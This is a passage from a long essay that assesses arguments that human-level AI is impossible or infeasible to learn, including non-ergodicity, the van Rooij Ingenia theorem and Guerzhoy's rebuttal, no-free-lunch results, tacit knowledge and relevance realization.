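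It is also a mistake to infer distribution shift from non-ergodicity. A process is non-ergodic if different histories have different long-run averages. Distribution shift occurs when the cases a system is used on differ from those it learned from. A process can be non-ergodic even if its rules never change.

### A non-ergodic coin that anyone can learn

A bag holds two coins. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the share of heads in any one history approaches either 0.2 or 0.8, while the average over both kinds of history is 0.5.

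It is also very easy to learn. Every head makes the 0.8 coin four times as likely relative to the other, and every tail makes it four times less likely, so after h heads and t tails:

odds in favour of the 0.8 coin = 4^(h − t)

Seven heads in ten flips already give odds of 256 to 1. After 30 flips, a learner who goes by the majority will name the wrong coin or face a tie less than once in 4,000 attempts. The learner can then predict the share of heads in all later flips.

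Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, tried nearly the same thing with transformers. Each training sequence recorded the flips of a single coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases, and the network had to predict the next flip. Its predictions improved along each sequence at almost exactly the rate that probability theory gives for an ideal observer. Given a fair coin, it did slightly worse at first, because an early head or tail suggested a biased coin, and then it corrected itself. With a large number of coins, an ideal observer's prediction error after n flips is higher than that of someone who knows the bias by about 1/(2n), in the paper's units.

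Riechers and colleagues also argue that language models adapt to what they read because ordinary text is non-ergodic. For example, "Mr" is often followed by "Dursley" in a Harry Potter book but by "Wonka" in another children's book, so a network trained to predict the next word learns to use the earlier text to identify the book. If they are right, non-ergodic training data teach a network to learn from its context, which is almost the opposite of what Landgrebe and Smith's argument suggests. But their proof covers only sequences from the same family of sources as the training data, so it doesn't apply to a kind of coin that was absent from training.

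A more general result comes from Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*. Many non-ergodic processes are mixtures. Chance first selects one of several simpler processes, and that process then generates the whole history. Suppose n observations are enough to learn any of the simpler processes with a probability of failure no greater than δ. If process i has probability πᵢ of being selected, then for the mixture:

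chance of failure = π₁ × (failure on process 1) + π₂ × (failure on process 2) + ... ≤ δ

So learning the mixture takes no more data than learning its hardest part. The learner only has to predict what will happen in the history it is in, not the average over all possible histories. A gambler with the 0.8 coin doesn't need to know the average of 0.5. Shalizi and Kontorovich mention a similar argument by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, that weather forecasters neither need nor benefit from a full dynamical model of the weather.

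These results require each simpler process to be learnable, and the averages of some take arbitrarily long to emerge. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) adds that knowing which simpler process one is in may not be enough to predict what comes next. It also identifies a finer division that is enough, and that an observer can learn in a weak sense. None of this helps with a process whose rules keep changing in new ways.

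### How much does the world repeat itself?

Change by itself doesn't defeat a learner either. Suppose someone returns the coin to the bag after every thousand flips and draws again. A learner who looks only at the last 30 flips will be wrong for a short while after some of the draws and right nearly all the rest of the time. If the bias instead changed at every flip with no pattern, past flips would be useless to the learner, but they would be just as useless to a person.

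Landgrebe and Smith therefore need the world to repeat itself so little that no machine can learn to act well in it, even though people can. The properties they list don't show that the world is like this. Cities, languages and bodies evolve and depend on context, but rush hours, grammatical patterns and the symptoms of measles recur.

Their argument is more convincing about rare and unprecedented events. Nobody has a representative sample of financial crises or wars, and a system that has performed well for ten years may fail in the eleventh because something that was constant in all its data has changed. Engineers can't prove that a self-driving car will always behave correctly, as they can with a sorting program. This is a good reason not to trust a machine with certain decisions, but human decision-makers also lack a representative sample of events like wars.

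### Whether a suitable program exists, and whether anyone can find it

Landgrebe and Smith consider two general results that their opponents cite. One is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε, however small. There is a network with a single hidden layer whose output g(x) stays within that margin everywhere in the range:

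|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the range

For example, ten artificial neurons that return zero for negative sums can produce a curve of ten straight segments that stays within 0.0025 of x² between 0 and 1. With a hundred neurons, the largest error falls to 0.000025. By this argument, if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it as closely as one likes.

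Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They are right, and a proof that a network could represent intelligence is no evidence that anyone will build that network. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues go further and argue that finding such weights is intractable. Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem assumes a fixed function and a bounded range of inputs, while real situations are open-ended and the right response keeps changing. This objection is weaker, because many changing functions become fixed when the input includes the context. The right answer to "Is the shop open?" changes from hour to hour, but it can be a fixed function of the question, the time and the shop's opening hours.

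The other result is really a conjecture about physics. The Church-Turing thesis, from 1936, holds that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything a person could by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger principle that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary Turing machines can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, then a computer can in principle simulate a brain.

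Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is unproven and that modern physics doesn't support it, because its models fit mainly artificial or idealised settings. They add that even if it were true, nobody could use it. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time t according to:

later state = e^(−iHt/ħ) × present state

Here ħ is a constant of nature, and H describes the energy of all the particles and how they interact. To apply the equation to a brain, we would have to specify H, the present state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and the surroundings the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with, and nobody can measure all of this.

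Their answer works against a plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but they concede that they don't claim a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. So a program that thinks as well as a person might exist, and they claim only that nobody can obtain it. To defend that claim, they have to rule out every way of finding such a program, including ways that don't start from a description of the brain.

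In *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a blogger objects that people often build things they can't model accurately, such as the internet and the global economy. A commenter replies that this misses the point, which the commenter takes to be that a network needs training data as varied as the situations it will face, and that no data set represents human intelligence in this way. This repeats the argument from distribution shift, so an answer to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle can't give it independent support.

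Landgrebe and Smith also say that an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce a single history of a non-ergodic system and couldn't predict an open environment. But a living brain also follows a single history and can't predict an open environment either. A simulation that coped as well as the person it copied would have human intelligence by any ordinary standard.

### Doing the same job by other means

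Rapaport's main objection is that AI researchers don't need to copy the brain. He says they aim for functional equivalence, which means doing the same job, whatever happens inside. One program may sort a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and another by splitting the list in half, sorting each half and merging them. Both produce the same alphabetical list. A machine could likewise match human thinking even if the human nervous system is too complex to model.

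Landgrebe and Smith hold that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system working, and point out that drugs and neurological diseases disturb thinking by disrupting only part of the brain. This shows that human thinking depends on many parts of the human brain, but it doesn't show that every thinking system needs those parts. Cutting a wire in a pocket calculator also stops it from adding correctly, but people can add without that wire.

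Rapaport also distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that nobody knows how to model complex systems, or that no possible mathematics could do so. Landgrebe and Smith claim the stronger meaning, and offer the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. It refers repeatedly to "known" or "existing" kinds of mathematics, and cites the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that no sufficiently large revolution in mathematics will come. Rapaport remarks that people who lived before calculus could have said the same about physics. The 2026 paper doesn't provide a proof either, and ends with its authors' opinion that humans are not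 capable of creating the mathematics required.

Rapaport also thinks the book sets the standard too high. It says that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks. But human drivers crash, and people miss puns and sometimes misjudge an emergency. Rapaport argues that all thinking must use partial models, because a mind that tried to take everything into account could never act. A balloonist, for example, needs to know how hot air behaves but would gain nothing from tracking each atom of it.

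The point also applies to superintelligence, since Bostrom's definition compares machines with people, not with a perfect predictor. Suppose an unfamiliar situation cuts a person's success rate from 90% to 60% and a machine's from 99% to 70%. Distribution shift has made the machine less reliable, and its performance isn't guaranteed, but it still succeeds more often than the person.

Rapaport's review rebuts the claim that AGI has been proved impossible, but it doesn't show that AGI can be built. He accepts that there is always a gap between a partial model and the world, and he doesn't know how small that gap must be for a machine to match people.

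### How do brains manage?

A child grows up in the same non-ergodic world as any machine and learns from a finite number of experiences. If a finite sample of such a world can't prepare a learner for new situations, it shouldn't prepare the child either. Yet people often deal with new situations well. Either the past contains more usable patterns than Landgrebe and Smith allow, or people have some way of coping that doesn't depend on the past.

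Landgrebe and Smith take the second view. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and add, "That is what we call intelligence". This describes the difference they see between brains and machines but doesn't explain it. To explain it, they would have to identify what in the brain produces adequate responses to new situations and show why no program could do the same. As materialists, they must think that some physical process is responsible. If they add that mathematics can't describe that process, they are repeating the premise that the objection challenged.

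People's responses to new situations also probably depend on preparation. An adult in an unfamiliar city has decades of experience with streets, signs and strangers. Even a newborn has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, in surroundings where dropped objects always fell and other animals always wanted food. Such a brain has inductive biases, which are built-in preferences that make a learner good at some kinds of problem and bad at others. If these biases explain how people handle novelty, then the past did prepare them, and the remaining question is whether engineers or training can give machines equally useful biases. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that this will happen soon, but non-ergodicity gives no reason to think it impossible.

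Landgrebe and Smith also argue that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the largely unconscious know-how that guides most of what people do. Little of this know-how is written down, so a system trained only on text probably misses much of it. But a robot can record its own movements and their results, and learn from those without anyone putting the skill into words. Such data can therefore be collected, though doing so is slow and expensive.

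Landgrebe and Smith make a prediction that others can test. They attribute high benchmark scores largely to leaked test questions and tuning to the tests, and expect tests with constantly renewed material to show machines failing on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, the prediction has already failed, because almost any long question a user types is absent from the training text, and AlphaGo Zero played Go at a superhuman level from positions it had never seen. A fairer reading is that machines will fail in new kinds of situation, such as a game whose rules resemble nothing in their training. Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever succeed, so, as they recognise, no number of failures could prove them right. But machines that regularly handled new kinds of situation as well as people do would be strong evidence against them.

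## The argument that human-like AI cannot be learned in feasible time

Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can obtain a program with human intelligence, because nobody can adequately model a complex system. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a suitable program exists, but argue that finding it by learning from human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time and data. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents this argument as a mathematical proof. If the proof is sound, it applies to every future learning method as well as to today's neural networks.

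### When faster computers don't help

Suppose someone has connected a lamp to some of the switches on a panel, so that it lights whenever an odd number of the connected switches are up. One way to find the connected switches is to check every possible set of switches against a record of past settings. With n switches there are 2ⁿ sets. A computer that checks a billion sets a second would take the following times:

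| Switches | Possible sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 60 | 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more switches in the same time.

A problem isn't intractable just because one method is slow, since a faster method may exist, as it does for the lamp. Each recorded setting gives an equation about which switches are connected. For a panel of 100 switches, a little over 100 varied records usually give enough equations, and a computer can solve them in about a million steps. Computer scientists call a method "polynomial-time" if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A problem is intractable if no polynomial-time method can solve it.

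Proving that no such method exists is extremely hard, so researchers usually show that a problem is "NP-hard" instead. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others, including many in timetabling and route planning, where researchers have searched for decades without finding one. Most computer scientists think no such fast methods exist, though nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and her colleagues' argument also depends on this assumption, but that is not a serious weakness.

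### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it, b. Dr Ingenia can draw any number of examples, without errors or bias, and can freely use any present or future learning method. They also assume that a program that behaves as required exists.

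The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given length K, that behaves approximately as people do. With probability at least δ(n), the search must produce a program for which:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The number of binary digits needed to describe a situation is n. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The learned program's success rate has to exceed that rate by ε(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may be very small, but they must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

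Suppose that in any given situation there are 1,024 possible behaviours, four of them human-like. Choosing at random succeeds 0.39% of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², a program that succeeds 0.40% of the time is good enough. If δ(n) is also 1/n², Dr Ingenia only has to find such a program once in 10,000 attempts. Real engineers have worse data and want a far better result, so van Rooij and colleagues treat the real task as at least as hard as AI-by-Learning.

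### How the proof works

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is known to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, one receives examples that pair a string of n binary digits, x, with a single digit, y. One also receives a length k and a promise that exactly one of two cases holds:

- an efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x perfectly;
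- no program that short predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1, so none does noticeably better than a coin toss.

The problem is to decide which case holds. This is hard because a short program can exist that no one is able to find, and the digits may look like coin tosses until someone finds it. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the cases apart is intractable.

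Now suppose that M is a fast method for AI-by-Learning. One could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give M the examples, with each x as a "situation", each y as a "behaviour" and k as the maximum length.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh examples.
3. Repeat many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

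If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly return one that beats chance in at least one of the runs. If no program beats chance, M can't return one that does. Testing is quick, since 40,000 fresh examples are enough to tell a success rate of 51% from one of 50%. So M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M can't exist, and call this the Ingenia theorem.

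### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that human-level AI is not inevitable, because anyone who calls it inevitable needs a feasible way to produce it. They also infer that any system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole capacity such as language or reasoning. They argue that such a system, which they call a "decoy", must be wrong in "exponentially many situations" however impressive it looks, because its builders will have used a fast procedure or stopped a slow one early. In their view, building a mind one capacity at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way to model the parts and join them would be a fast way to model the whole.

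Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, some of these conclusions wouldn't follow. The theorem describes how the computation required grows as situations become more complex, but it doesn't give the level of complexity at which learning becomes infeasible. AI's failures on rigorous tests fit the theorem, as Van Rooij and colleagues say, but one would expect such failures from any unfinished technology. They also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, which makes it hard to see what evidence could count against them.

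A bigger limitation of the argument, when applied to superintelligence, is that it requires Dr Ingenia's program to resemble people, not outperform them. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, so its training was not an instance of the AI-by-Learning task, and a program that plays better than every person may not play like a person at all. Human likeness is a sensible standard for van Rooij and her colleagues, who worry that psychologists will mistake AI systems for models of the mind. But a system that is a decoy in their sense can still do its work better than people.

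### The same proof for dark and bright pictures

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied in November 2024 with *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He argues that the proof fails to establish the conclusion it claims because it uses no facts about human behaviour. He tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with a very easy task, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is below or above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

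A four-pixel picture with brightnesses of 10, 200, 90 and 60 has an average of 90, so it counts as dark. A program can learn the task from labelled pictures by calculating each picture's average and putting its cutoff halfway between the brightest "dark" picture and the darkest "bright" one. If the averages are spread evenly over the scale, then after 1,000 examples the program will mislabel about one new picture in 2,000.

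Yet the proof seems to show that this task is intractable. Suppose each picture is a situation, each label is a behaviour, and M learns the labels quickly. We can then give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the programs it returns, and derive the same contradiction. This would mean that M can't exist, although the last paragraph described it.

The mistake is giving M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. M can sort pictures by brightness, but those examples aren't pictures labelled by brightness, so nothing guarantees that M can learn from them. Similarly, a method that learns human behaviour can't necessarily learn from the strings of digits in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy also applies the test to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012.

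The appendix of the 2024 paper avoids the mistake by requiring M to succeed "regardless of the distribution", meaning whatever process generates the examples. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work on that reading. But Dr Ingenia's task then becomes learning almost any rule from examples, and computer scientists already knew that some rules that are easy to compute can't be learned efficiently. The theorem shows only that every fast learning method fails on some data, which may differ from one method to another. To reach their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that every fast learning method fails on human behaviour in particular.

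This also undermines the claim that Dr Ingenia's task sets a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one. Her perfect data and low pass mark make her task easier, but she must also handle every distribution, which may make it much harder.

Guerzhoy compares the error to a mistake about satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether the statements in a set can each be made true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Suppose a host has to choose guests under conditions such as "Ann, Ben or Carla must come". For 100 possible guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ guest lists, and no known method is fast for every set of conditions. But if each condition involves only two people, the problem is easy. When the condition is "Ann or Ben must come", leaving out Ann forces the host to invite Ben, which may force another choice, and a computer can follow these chains quickly. So the host can't conclude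 that a particular party is impossible to plan just because the general problem is NP-hard. The host would have to examine the actual conditions, and van Rooij and colleagues don't do the equivalent for human behaviour.

### No free lunch and inductive bias

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow grammar, and the scenes people respond to contain objects with edges and surfaces. These regularities matter because a learner can't generalise without assuming something about what it will encounter.

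The no-free-lunch theorems show that all methods of learning from examples perform equally well when every problem is equally likely (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Impossibility Results in AI*). For example, a learner might see that a lamp controlled by two switches is off when both are down and on when either one alone is up. With both up, the lamp will be on if the rule is "at least one switch is up" and off if the rule is "exactly one switch is up". There are 16 possible rules for two switches. If all are equally likely, any learner that has seen three of the four settings will be right about the last one exactly half the time.

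The theorems apply to brains as much as to computers, so they can't show that people have an advantage. They also depend on giving every problem equal weight. Ten switches allow 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, nearly all of which look like random noise, while the rules that matter in ordinary life are a tiny, unusually orderly fraction. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument against general intelligence uses the theorem and has the same weakness, since a machine could fail on random noise and still excel at everything people care about.

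A learner with a suitable inductive bias, or built-in preference, can use that order. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, the type that succeeded on ImageNet. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so once it learns to detect an ear in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. This helps with photographs, where objects can appear in any position, but not with data that lack this regularity.

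The wrong bias can make an easy problem infeasible to learn. *The subset parity learning problem*, a LessWrong essay, discusses a proof that gradient-based learning can't solve the lamp puzzle in polynomial time. A guess that includes every connected switch except one still predicts the lamp no better than chance, so the learner gets no sign that it is close. The method that solves equations succeeds because it assumes that the lamp lights whenever an odd number of the connected switches are up. Present training methods therefore have provable limits, but people can't spot such a rule among 100 switches by looking either. To use this as an argument against human-like AI, a sceptic would need to find something that people learn easily but no feasible method can learn.

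### Whether the proof can be repaired

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers it significant that the theorem concerns only data that a program can generate efficiently. This restriction excludes some of the hardest cases, but it admits much that people never produce, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which quickly scrambles a message in a way that nobody knows how to reverse.

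Guerzhoy doubts the objection that human behaviour contains the hard cases because people can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function. People have limited working memory, so they would do such calculations on paper, and the rule might be easy to learn if the training data included their notes. Hiding the notes can make the task impossible, but not only for machines. If someone encrypts a message with a secret random key, neither a machine nor another person can predict the result without the key. Most algorithms that people carry out also exist as computer code, which the training data could include.

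Guerzhoy argues that the theorem leaves open whether human-like AI is tractable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-like AI to be inevitable, and he accepts that researchers may never find the right inductive biases for it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) extends this approach by translating common arguments against language models into the terms of computing theory, to separate proven results from conjecture and intuition. By that standard, the claim that human behaviour is intractable to learn is a conjecture.

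In 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They cited the theorem as proof that training AI to human-level cognition is intractable, and wrote that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". They don't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij as saying that even with astronomical resources, technology companies "won't even be able to get close".

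The paper's wording became slightly more cautious before publication. The draft said that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way, while the published version says they "cannot realistically" do so in a reliable and domain-general way. Van Rooij and Guest also allow that AI may mimic people on well-defined tasks. That concession makes their position easier to reconcile with successful AI products, but it doesn't supply the missing step about human behaviour.

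### Children and evolution had finite resources too

Every human mind came from a process with limited time and data. A child sees a small sample of human behaviour and grows up to behave like a human. If no feasible method could learn human behaviour from examples, children couldn't do it either.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children inherit useful inductive biases from evolution, but their theorem is supposed to cover every method, including one that starts with biases as good as a child's. The fact that children learn is therefore strong evidence that the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour in the way van Rooij and colleagues suppose. It is much weaker evidence that engineers will succeed, because they would have to discover biases comparable to the ones children inherit.

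Evolution produced that head start, also with finite resources. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so the number of possible genomes of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. Evolution tried only a tiny fraction of them. It succeeded by keeping small improvements and building on them, so a huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a search hopeless. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and countless animals, and engineers may not be able to run an equivalent search.

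Evolution also didn't have to match a target set in advance. Dr Ingenia has to reproduce human behaviour, whereas evolution could have produced a quite different intelligent animal. Engineers who want a capable machine, whether or not it resembles a person, have similar freedom.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, another LessWrong essay, argues that evolution's success in producing intelligence may reflect a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, everyone able to ask how it arose would live on one of those planets. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not that it was likely to. The essay conjectures that human intelligence combines an easy part with a part so complex that designing it from scratch is intractable. Engineers would then have to copy the hard part from the brain and improve the easy part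 to build superhuman AI. The conjecture is speculative, but even if it is right, engineers wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search, because they can study the brains it produced.

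## The argument that living minds do what no program can

Landgrebe and Smith, like van Rooij and her colleagues, argue only that nobody will find a program with human intelligence. Other sceptics think that no such program can exist, because living minds do something no program can. They have looked for this ability in the skills of the body, an organism's need to keep itself alive, mathematical insight and the continuous physics of the brain.

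### Ability and consciousness

Several famous arguments of this kind concern understanding or experience rather than ability. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to the ones that come in. Chinese speakers outside think they are writing to a fluent speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (Bishop, 2020).

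The thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are good. If one answer described a cure for a disease, the cure would work even though nobody in the room understood it. So Searle could be right about understanding, and a machine could still outperform people at everything.

Bishop accepts that networks play some games at a superhuman level but denies that a computer can understand anything. He also describes genuine understanding as applying knowledge from one domain to another. This is an ability, and researchers can test a machine for it without settling whether Searle was right.

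Alexander Lerchner, a neuroscientist at Google DeepMind, uses the term "abstraction fallacy" for the idea that pure logic could reproduce consciousness without the physical processes behind it. *IAs nunca serão conscientes, diz pesquisador do Google*, an article about his paper in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, also claims that thought requires consciousness. That claim needs its own argument, because a pocket calculator adds correctly without being conscious.

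Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on biology. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, distinguish two versions of this view. In the first, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still not be conscious. Anyone who believes this grants that the machine could be as capable as a person. In the second, biology makes possible a kind of information processing that machines can't do, which could limit their abilities too.

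Klatzmann and Doerig say that supporting the second version requires showing both that a feature is unique to biology and that it matters for consciousness. They warn against moving "from difference to exclusivity", that is, from saying that brains differ from computers to saying that only brains can be conscious. Their paper is about consciousness, but a sceptic about AI's abilities has to meet the same two requirements.

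### Knowledge nobody can put into words

A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the turn should follow this rule:

curvature = constant / speed²

To stay balanced, a cyclist going twice as fast should turn a quarter as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help them ride. Polanyi called practical knowledge like theirs "tacit" and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

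The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this idea against AI in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that much human knowledge is tacit and so can't be written into a computer program. He and his brother Stuart later added that beginners follow explicit rules while experts mostly don't, and that experts perform worse when they try to state their rules. This was a good objection to the expert systems of the time, programs built from rules that specialists dictated.

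Neural networks don't need anyone to state the rules. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, agrees that AlphaGo handles tacit knowledge. Strong Go players often choose a move by intuition and can say only that a position has "good shape", yet AlphaGo learned to judge positions from examples and from playing against itself. Fjelland still defends Dreyfus. He argues that Go belongs to an idealised world like that of mathematical physics, and that "computers are not in the world", whereas people grow up in a culture, have bodies and act on things.

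One consequence, he argues, is that computers can't learn about causes. Suppose a storm follows on 80% of the days when a barometer is low and on 10% of other days:

P(storm | low barometer) = 0.8

P(storm | barometer not low) = 0.1

These figures alone don't show whether low readings cause storms. Someone who pushes the barometer's needle down by hand will find that they don't. Fjelland is right that interventions like this reveal causes in a way correlations often can't. But programs can intervene too. A coding system does so when it changes one line of code, runs it and checks whether an error has gone. Robots can do the same with physical objects. Language models also learn from written reports of people's experiments.

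Fjelland predicted that computers would fail the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. His evidence was a conversation with Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won a yearly contest based on the test. He asked whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why. Current language models explain such things easily, and Klatzmann and Doerig write that AI systems have arguably passed the test. Passing counts against the claim that a system has to grow up in a human culture before it can talk like someone who did, but it doesn't prove general intelligence, because a short conversation can hide many weaknesses.

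Fjelland also retells the writer Theodore Roszak's story about a skilled psychiatrist whose patients all get worse. They have nightmares and believe that hostile people are watching them. Then we learn that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. The story shows that the patients' behaviour makes no sense without its context. But readers who have never been in a camp learn that context from a single sentence, which a language model can also read.

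Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, restates the tacit-knowledge case against AI. His publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of knowledge that he thinks "elude machine learning": common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. He points to Cyc, a project that spent 40 years collecting 25 million statements of common sense and still didn't make expert systems into experts. He argues that computers can't acquire tacit knowledge because they process only what someone can encode, and nobody can encode it.

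Cyc is evidence that people can't write common sense down as a list of facts, but encoding a skill doesn't require describing it. A virtuoso violinist may be unable to explain her bowing, but cameras and motion sensors can record it, and a network can learn from the recordings. Denning expects neural networks to develop a tacit knowledge of their own that people can't read, so he accepts that a machine can hold knowledge nobody has put into words. He adds that a robot can't grasp how the violinist feels while playing. The robot may be unable to grasp that experience, but the audience could still prefer its performance.

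Bodily skills remain the best case for his view, because a video of a violinist doesn't show how hard her fingers press. A robot can measure those forces itself, and if it earns a reward for every second it keeps a bicycle upright, it can learn to balance without Polanyi's formula. But collecting such data is slow, as it is for the practical know-how that Landgrebe and Smith discuss. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record about 7 million hours a year, and they would break things and wear out. Simulated practice costs less but is less reliable for soft or slippery objects. A sceptic can therefore reasonably expect machines to master surgery or plumbing later than law or mathematics. To argue that they never will, the sceptic would have to name a bodily skill that a robot couldn't learn from any sensor readings or any amount of practice.

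### Whether relevance requires being alive

Even a machine with a body might not be able to tell what matters in a situation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem in 1984 with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The first version pulls out the wagon that carries the battery without considering that the bomb is also on it. The designers then build a robot that works out all the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes while the robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

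Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can fully solve this problem:

1. Before solving a problem, an agent has to pick out the features of the situation that matter.
2. An algorithm can pick them out only by searching a defined set of possibilities.
3. Deciding what belongs in that set again requires knowing what matters, which would take another search, and so on without end.

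Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms avoid the regress because they have to keep themselves alive. Food and poison matter to a bacterium because its survival depends on them, while in their view nothing matters to a program. They accept that algorithms can imitate the process superficially.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) gives the biological basis of the argument. A living cell makes its own parts. Its genes encode the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes work only in the chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. Biologists call this self-production "autopoiesis". Jaeger infers that staying alive is the cell's own goal, whereas people give a program its goals. A cell also has no clear division between hardware and software, and it lives in a "large world", where most problems are poorly defined. He argues that a program stays in a "small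 world" of code and formatted data.

The bacterium is a poor example for the argument. *E. coli* swims straight for longer when the concentration of a nutrient is rising, and changes direction sooner when it is falling. A short program can follow the same rule. The bacterium doesn't have to search for what is relevant, because evolution has already determined which chemicals its receptors respond to. Jaeger himself says that simple evolved mechanisms often pick out what is relevant. The regress therefore affects only a system that has to justify every choice of what to consider through an earlier search, as Dennett's second robot did.

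Training can settle what a network responds to in much the same way. When a transformer processes a word, it gives each earlier word a score and turns the scores into weights:

weight of word i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all the words)

Suppose a model reads "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big" and has to identify what was too big. If "trophy" scores 2 and "suitcase" scores 0, and we ignore the other words, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Real models combine many such weightings. No one lists the relevant facts beforehand, because the network computes the scores using parameters it learned in training. A network can still learn to rely on the wrong features, as the early vision networks that relied on texture did. The regress argument can't settle in advance how well the learned weighting will carry over to new situations, so we have to measure it.

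Jaeger and colleagues could answer that nobody can list in advance everything that might become relevant. That's true, but it applies to people as well as programs. An online review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* suggests that less conventional kinds of computing might solve the problem of relevance and still count as computation.

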